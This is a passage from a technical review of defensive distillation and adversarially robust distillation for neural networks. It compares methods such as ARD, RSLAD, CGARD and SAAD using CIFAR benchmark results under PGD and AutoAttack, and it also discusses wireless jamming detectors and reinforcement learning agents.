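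The jamming detector came from an earlier study, Chiejina and colleagues' *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2024), in which the attacker had full access to the model. Gajjar and colleagues achieved a similar effect on the undefended detector without that access, using an ε only 0.09 larger.

They then defended the detector with distillation or adversarial training. Distillation increased the average perturbation distance needed to fool it by 0.05, and adversarial training by 0.16. For adversarial training, they made seven altered versions of each of 1,500 spectrograms, with ε between 0.02 and 0.5, and trained on these 10,500 and the originals.

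Their paper defines this distance as an average L2 distance, but the figures do not fit that definition. It reports a distance of 0.05 for FGSM at ε = 0.05, whereas changing every value in a 128 × 128 colour image by 0.05 would give an L2 distance of about 11. The figures are more likely average changes per input value.

The undefended detector's accuracy was 50% at a distance of roughly 0.14. Gajjar and colleagues also report that a distance of 0.35 defeats adversarial training, which would imply a distance of 0.19 for the undefended detector. By these figures, distillation increased the change an attack needed by a quarter to a third, and adversarial training roughly doubled it.

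The attacker sees only the distilled network's predicted classes, so hidden gradients cannot explain the gain from distillation. Gajjar and colleagues think the attack succeeded because the surrogate closely copied the distilled network's class boundaries, which made the distilled network's gradients irrelevant. Papernot and colleagues had found the same weakness on MNIST with their substitute networks.

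However, an attack through a surrogate also depends on how well the surrogate matches the model it copies, so a gap of 0.05 could partly reflect a less accurate surrogate. Gajjar and colleagues do not state the temperature or describe how they trained the distilled network, so it is unclear whether they followed the original defensive distillation procedure.

On the power-saving app, the attacker tried to force a particular decision, such as switching off cells at a busy time, which pushes their users onto the remaining cells and slows everyone's connection. Adversarial training generally defended against this attack better than distillation. Distillation did better at small values of ε, but its results were uneven at larger ones. The comparison may favour adversarial training, because its training examples came from the same DenseNet surrogate that the attacker used. An attacker with a different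 surrogate might have succeeded more often against it.

### Reinforcement learning

In deep reinforcement learning, a network called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work from 2021 to 2025, still lists distillation as a defence for these agents, alongside adversarial training and methods for detecting attacks.

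An agent can be attacked in more ways than an image classifier. Wu and colleagues distinguish attacks on the agent's observations, its actions, its rewards and the model itself. Defensive distillation is relevant mainly to attacks on observations, which are the agent's input. An attacker who falsifies the rewards during training could teach the agent the wrong behaviour, and distillation would then pass that behaviour on to the second network.

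The right test depends on the type of agent. Some agents output a probability for each action, and if these come from a softmax, enlarged logits can hide the gradients as in an image classifier. An attack on such an agent should use the logits directly or rescale them before the softmax. Other agents estimate the future reward of each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. These estimates do not pass through a softmax, so the defender would have to add one to apply a temperature, and an attacker with access to the model could ignore it and use the estimates directly.

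## Distillation from adversarially trained teachers

In several of the comparisons so far, adversarial training made networks more robust than distillation did. Later researchers combined the two, training a student against adversarial examples and giving it a robust teacher's soft labels. Their experiments help show whether soft labels are useful when the robustness comes from another source. The main experiments use CIFAR-10 and an L∞ budget of 8/255, so an attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on the usual 0-255 scale.

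### Projected gradient descent and the min-max objective

Madry, Makelov and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It places one optimisation problem inside another:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} J(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, J is the loss, and E is the average over the training images. The inner problem is to find the permitted change δ that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

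Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical for a large network, so the trainer approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The search usually starts at a random point close to the image and repeats the step

x_{k+1} = Π( x_k + η · sign(∇ₓ J(x_k, y)) )

where η is the step size and Π moves every pixel that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. A common setting is ten steps of 2/255. Ten such steps could carry a pixel across the whole permitted range, which is 16/255 wide, so the search can reverse a change that looked good at first. FGSM takes only one step and cannot do this.

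If PGD often got stuck at poor solutions, the network would train on weak examples and seem more robust than it was. Madry and colleagues found that searches from different random starting points often reached similarly good solutions. They took this as good evidence that PGD solves the inner problem well enough for training.

Adversarial training works best on large networks, which are too slow for phones and other small devices. Distillation therefore became useful again for its original purpose, compressing large networks into smaller ones.

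### Adversarially Robust Distillation

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, proposed a method of the same name (ARD) for passing a large network's robustness on to a small one. For each training image, the student minimises

α t² · KL(S_t(x + δ), T_t(x)) + (1 − α) · J(S_t(x), y)

S_t and T_t are the student's and teacher's output probabilities at temperature t. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero only if they are equal.

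The first term trains the student to give the same output on the altered image x + δ as the teacher gives on the original x. To find δ, the trainer runs PGD on the current student, which searches for the change that most raises the student's loss for the correct class. The second term is the ordinary classification loss on the clean image. Goldblum and colleagues set α to 1 in most of their tests, which removes the second term, so the correct label is used only in the search for δ.

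They also tried giving the teacher the altered image, but this made the student less accurate both on clean images and under attack. Using the clean image also lets the trainer compute the teacher's outputs in advance and store them.

The temperature was 30 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. As in Hinton and colleagues' method, the factor t² makes up for the smaller gradients, and at high temperatures the student in effect matches the teacher's logits. Here the student learns to give the altered image the same logits that the teacher gives the clean one.

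The teacher did not train at a high temperature, so these logits are of ordinary size and ARD does not cause the vanishing gradients of the 2015 method. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled a robust teacher on clean images only, the student's accuracy under attack was 35.4% at a temperature of 1 and between 38.2% and 38.7% at every temperature they tried from 10 to 100.

### How much the teacher contributes

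Goldblum and colleagues tested enough combinations to separate the effect of the soft labels from that of the adversarial examples. In the table, the student is always MobileNetV2, with about 2.3 million parameters, and the teacher, when there is one, is a ResNet-18 with about 11.2 million. The attack is 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10.

| Labels for the student | Training images | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
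|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels, ordinary teacher | Clean | 93.53 | 0.0 |
| Soft labels, robust teacher | Clean | 76.86 | 38.21 |
| Hard labels, no teacher | Adversarial | 80.50 | 46.90 |
| Soft labels, ordinary teacher (ARD) | Adversarial | 84.18 | 44.61 |
| Soft labels, robust teacher (ARD) | Adversarial | 79.47 | 50.22 |

A student trained on clean images with an ordinary teacher had no robustness. Goldblum and colleagues say this confirms that defensive distillation does not work, but they seem to have raised the temperature only for the distillation step. A network distilled by the full 2015 procedure might have done better in this test, because PGD normally follows the gradient that saturated outputs hide.

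A student trained only on a robust teacher's soft labels for clean images kept most of the teacher's accuracy under attack (38.21%, compared with 44.46%). The student was not trained on adversarial examples, so its robustness must have come from the teacher. The transfer was fragile. Giving the hard labels a little weight, by reducing α from 1 to 0.99, lowered the student's accuracy under attack to 28.36%, and at α = 0.95 it was only 9.65%.

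Larger teachers also passed on much less robustness. An adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10, with about 46 million parameters, was 45.75% accurate under attack, but its student was only 5.46% accurate. The same student classified 92.49% of clean images correctly, 8 points more than its teacher and almost as many as the student of an ordinary teacher. The student probably gained little robustness because the large teacher was nearly certain about most training images, so its soft labels contained little information beyond the correct class.

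A student trained on adversarial examples reached 44.61% with soft labels from an ordinary teacher, 46.90% with hard labels and no teacher, and 50.22% with soft labels from a robust teacher. Most of the student's robustness therefore came from its own adversarial examples, and the robust teacher's soft labels added about 3 points over hard labels. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) similarly describes adversarial training as the real source of robustness and distillation as an efficient way to transfer it.

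The gain was larger on CIFAR-100. A small network distilled from a WideResNet with ARD reached 27.64% accuracy under attack, close to its teacher's 28.36%. The same network reached 22.80% without a teacher and 1.30% when distilled on clean images alone.

A stronger PGD attack with 1,000 steps barely changed the CIFAR-10 results, lowering the accuracy of an ARD student with a WideResNet teacher from 50.42% to 49.98%. But a convincing test also needs other kinds of attacks.

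### AutoAttack

Most later papers use AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed set of four attacks. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail to change its class:

- The first is a version of PGD that follows the cross-entropy loss and chooses its own step size. The step starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints the attack halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and continues from the best image so far.
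- The second uses the same search with a loss based on ratios of logit differences. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes.
- The fourth, Square Attack, uses up to 5,000 queries per image and no gradients.

Saturated outputs can stop only the first of these searches the way they stopped FGSM, because the second and third do not depend on the scale of the logits and the fourth does not need gradients.

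Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases it found a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

### Robust soft labels in every part of the loss

ARD still uses the correct label to search for adversarial examples, and also in the loss if α is below 1. Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, replaced it everywhere with the robust teacher's output. Their method, RSLAD, minimises

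(1 − α) · KL(S(x), T(x)) + α · KL(S(x′), T(x))

where x′ is the image within the budget that maximises KL(S(x′), T(x)). The first term matches the student to the teacher on clean images and the second on adversarial ones. The teacher again processes only clean images. Zi and colleagues fixed the temperature at 1 because they found that robust soft labels made a higher one unnecessary.

RSLAD's search finds different adversarial examples from ARD's. Suppose the teacher gives a picture probabilities of 0.6 for "cat", the correct class, and 0.3 for "dog". A change that raises the student's probability for "cat" to 0.99 lowers the loss for the correct class, so ARD's search would avoid it. RSLAD's search may choose it because it moves the student's output away from the teacher's. The student then learns to match both the teacher's answer and its uncertainty under attack.

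With a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, RSLAD reached 51.49% accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.38% on clean images. ARD reached 49.19% and 83.93%, and standard adversarial training without a teacher reached 45.83% and 83.38%. RSLAD's advantage over ARD was partly due to longer training. When Zi and colleagues trained ARD for 300 epochs, as they had RSLAD, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 49.70%.

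On this student, ARD's larger teacher brought no more robustness than TRADES, a form of adversarial training that needs no separate teacher and reached 49.23% under AutoAttack. On MobileNetV2, ARD was about 1 point ahead. TRADES adds a penalty for differences between a network's outputs on clean and altered images. Zi and colleagues regard it as a kind of self-distillation, because the network's own output on the clean image serves as the soft label.

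Zi and colleagues also ran RSLAD with three kinds of soft label. Students reached 51.49% accuracy under AutoAttack with a robust teacher's labels, 47.88% with labels from label smoothing, and 42.87% with an ordinary teacher's labels. Like Goldblum and colleagues' results, this means that softness alone does not make labels helpful. An ordinary teacher's confident outputs contain no information about which answers remain reliable under attack.

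When a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, it is usually a sign of gradient masking, and RSLAD does not show this sign. The white-box attack PGD, run for 20 steps, reduced the ResNet-18 student's accuracy to 54.24%, while the black-box Square Attack alone left it at 57.90%.

### The strongest results of 2025 and 2026

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, compared eight earlier methods with their own, CGARD. CGARD searches for two altered versions of each training image. The first is an adversarial example for the student. On the second, the teacher must be at least as confident in the correct class as it is on the clean image. The search pushes the student's output on the first away from the teacher's output on the second. The student then learns to make its output on the adversarial example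 match the teacher's outputs on both images.

The table gives their results for some of the methods. The teacher is a WideResNet-34-10. AA is accuracy under AutoAttack. AdaAD, from 2023, searches for one altered image on which the student and the teacher disagree most. Squeeze training is a form of adversarial training that has no teacher and also uses altered images with a low loss.

| Training | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10: clean / AA (%) | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10: clean / AA (%) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100: clean / AA (%) |
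|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.28 / 0.00 | 91.82 / 0.00 | 77.72 / 0.00 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 82.50 / 48.04 | 79.99 / 45.11 | 57.52 / 24.68 |
| Squeeze training | 83.43 / 50.01 | 80.05 / 47.12 | 55.75 / 26.04 |
| ARD | 83.29 / 50.01 | 81.80 / 48.67 | 58.44 / 26.42 |
| RSLAD | 82.98 / 51.49 | 83.11 / 50.28 | 56.55 / 28.00 |
| AdaAD | 84.28 / 52.02 | 83.86 / 49.95 | 58.91 / 27.80 |
| CGARD | 82.96 / 52.46 | 82.19 / 50.86 | 56.93 / 28.49 |
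| Teacher | 84.75 / 54.33 | 84.75 / 54.33 | 59.40 / 29.19 |

CGARD gained 3.8 to 5.8 points over standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. Squeeze training is a fairer baseline because Li and colleagues used it to train the teacher, and the gain over it was 2.4 to 3.8 points. The best ResNet-18 students came within about 2 points of a much larger teacher, and the best MobileNetV2 students came within 4.

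The differences between the newer methods are small. CGARD's lead over the best earlier method was 0.44 to 0.72 points, and Li and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs. Results for TRADES on a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack vary between papers by more than the whole improvement from RSLAD to CGARD. Zi and colleagues measured 49.23%, Li and colleagues 47.63%, and Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, 46.46%.

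With a different teacher, several methods did slightly better than CGARD on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 student trained with Lee and Chung's own method, SAAD, scored 52.69% under AutoAttack and 85.78% on clean images. IGDM, an earlier method that also passes on information about the teacher's gradients, reached 52.55% and 85.31% with the same teacher. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs in 200 classes, SAAD reached 23.42% under AutoAttack and 57.16% on clean images, compared with 13.33% and 42.06% for TRADES without a teacher.

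The teacher in these CIFAR-10 tests was itself a product of distillation. Chen and Lee (2021), in *LTD*, had trained such networks with soft labels from an ordinary teacher. Their loss has two parts:

L(S(x), T_τ(x)) + λ · ΔL(x′, x)

The first part of the loss fits the student's output on the clean image to the teacher's soft label at a low temperature τ. The second penalises the difference between the student's outputs on the clean and adversarial images, with a weight λ of around 6. Unlike the 2015 method, LTD keeps the teacher's temperature low and uses a different, fixed temperature for the student. Chen and Lee made this choice to avoid gradient masking.

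LTD applies an ordinary teacher's labels only to clean images, and the adversarial part of its loss does not use the teacher. This may explain why LTD seems to contradict Zi and colleagues' finding that such labels do harm. Chen and Lee also tuned the temperature so that the labels show which classes resemble each other. Papernot and colleagues hoped for a similar benefit from soft labels in 2015, but in LTD the robustness comes from the adversarial examples.

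### When a stronger teacher gives a weaker student

Zi and colleagues distilled ResNet-18 students from six teachers of increasing size. The students' robustness rose with teacher size up to WideResNet-34-10, then fell. They called this robust saturation and attributed it to teachers too complex for the student to learn from. Lee and Chung later tested stronger teachers from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, and found that size alone did not explain the effect. The table shows four of these teachers, each distilled into a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 with RSLAD.

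| Teacher | Teacher, AA (%) | Student, AA (%) | Student's fall from its peak (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 (LTD) | 56.94 | 52.21 | 0.15 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38 | 41.08 | 7.01 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20 | 50.94 | 0.20 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 44.07 | 5.44 |

The most robust teacher produced a student 8 points worse than the least robust teacher's. This student was also less robust than the same network trained by TRADES without a teacher, at 46.46%. The smallest teacher produced the worst student.

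The last column measures robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. Lee and Chung measure it with PGD. The two teachers whose students overfitted assigned almost all probability to the correct class, even on images that the attack had altered to make the student misclassify them, so their soft labels were close to hard labels. To test whether this confidence was the cause, Lee and Chung took a good teacher, the WideResNet-70-16, and gradually mixed the correct label into its outputs. The students' outputs under attack became less stable, and overfitting increased with this instability. Since the teacher stayed the same, this is better evidence than comparing different networks.

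They also measured how often an attack on the student affected the teacher. They counted an image as transferable if the teacher's output on the version made to attack the student was closer to its output on the version made to attack the teacher than to its output on the clean image. This was true of 98% of the training images for the LTD teacher but only 20% for the most robust teacher.

SAAD therefore gives more weight to training images on which the teacher is uncertain under the student's attack. With the WideResNet-94-16 as teacher, it raised the student's accuracy under AutoAttack to 50.34%, compared with 44.94% for the best earlier method. The student of the weaker LTD teacher was still more accurate.

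Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the problem to images that a small network cannot learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 networks of each architecture in six ways. All 60 ResNet-18 networks failed on the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The number was 8,979 for MobileNetV2 and 1,559 for the much larger WideResNet-34-10. A large teacher can thus be rightly confident about an image whose robust features the student cannot represent. The student can match that confidence only by memorising accidental details of the image, which makes the student easier to attack.

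Lee and Chung proved that this happens in a simplified model with two classes and a two-layer student. After enough training, a confident teacher leaves the student with an error rate under attack of at least about one half, even on new learnable images. An uncertain teacher lets that error approach zero. The proof assumes that the student cannot use one of the two robust features, so it shows that the mechanism is possible but not how common it is. Experiments on CIFAR-10 fit the theory. When they replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones, the confident teacher's student became less robust, while the uncertain teacher's student remained stable.

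The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method. Across five distillation methods, students of a very confident teacher averaged 40.68% accuracy under AutoAttack, while students of an uncertain teacher averaged 50.59%. IGDM gave the best result, with 52.73% under AutoAttack and 85.26% on clean images. Lee and Chung suggest choosing a teacher by its uncertainty on the images that a reference model fails to learn, because the teacher's own robustness was a misleading guide. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) also found that students were most robust when the teacher's training was stopped at an intermediate point.

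### Accuracy, cost and other attacks

All these students lose accuracy on clean images. In Li and colleagues' tests, the ordinary ResNet-18 misclassified about 5% of the CIFAR-10 test images and the CGARD student about 17%. Training on hard labels as well can recover some of this accuracy but reduces robustness, and *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* found a good compromise when the hard labels and the teacher's outputs had roughly equal weight. Lee and Chung's variant, SAAD-C, adds the teacher's clean outputs mainly for images that do not transfer. With the WideResNet-94-16 teacher, it raised clean accuracy from 84.27% to 85.54% and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.2 points.

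Training is also slow. On one graphics processor, Goldblum and colleagues needed about 41 hours to train MobileNetV2 with either ARD or adversarial training, and 5 hours with distillation on clean images, excluding the teacher's training. A faster version of ARD, which updates the image and the weights from the same gradient computation, also took 5 hours but reached only 37.07% accuracy under PGD. CGARD cannot rely on stored teacher outputs because its search requires the teacher's gradients at every step.

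The robustness is also partly specific to the attacks used in training. Lee and Chung took a SAAD student with 50.35% accuracy under AutoAttack and tested it against six other kinds of attack, including larger changes to the input and changes not bounded by an L_p distance. Its average accuracy fell to 27.19%, which was still higher than that of students trained with any of the earlier methods they compared.

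AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, even within the budget. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applies the idea of a robust teacher to training for certified robustness, which means proving that no adversarial example exists within the budget.
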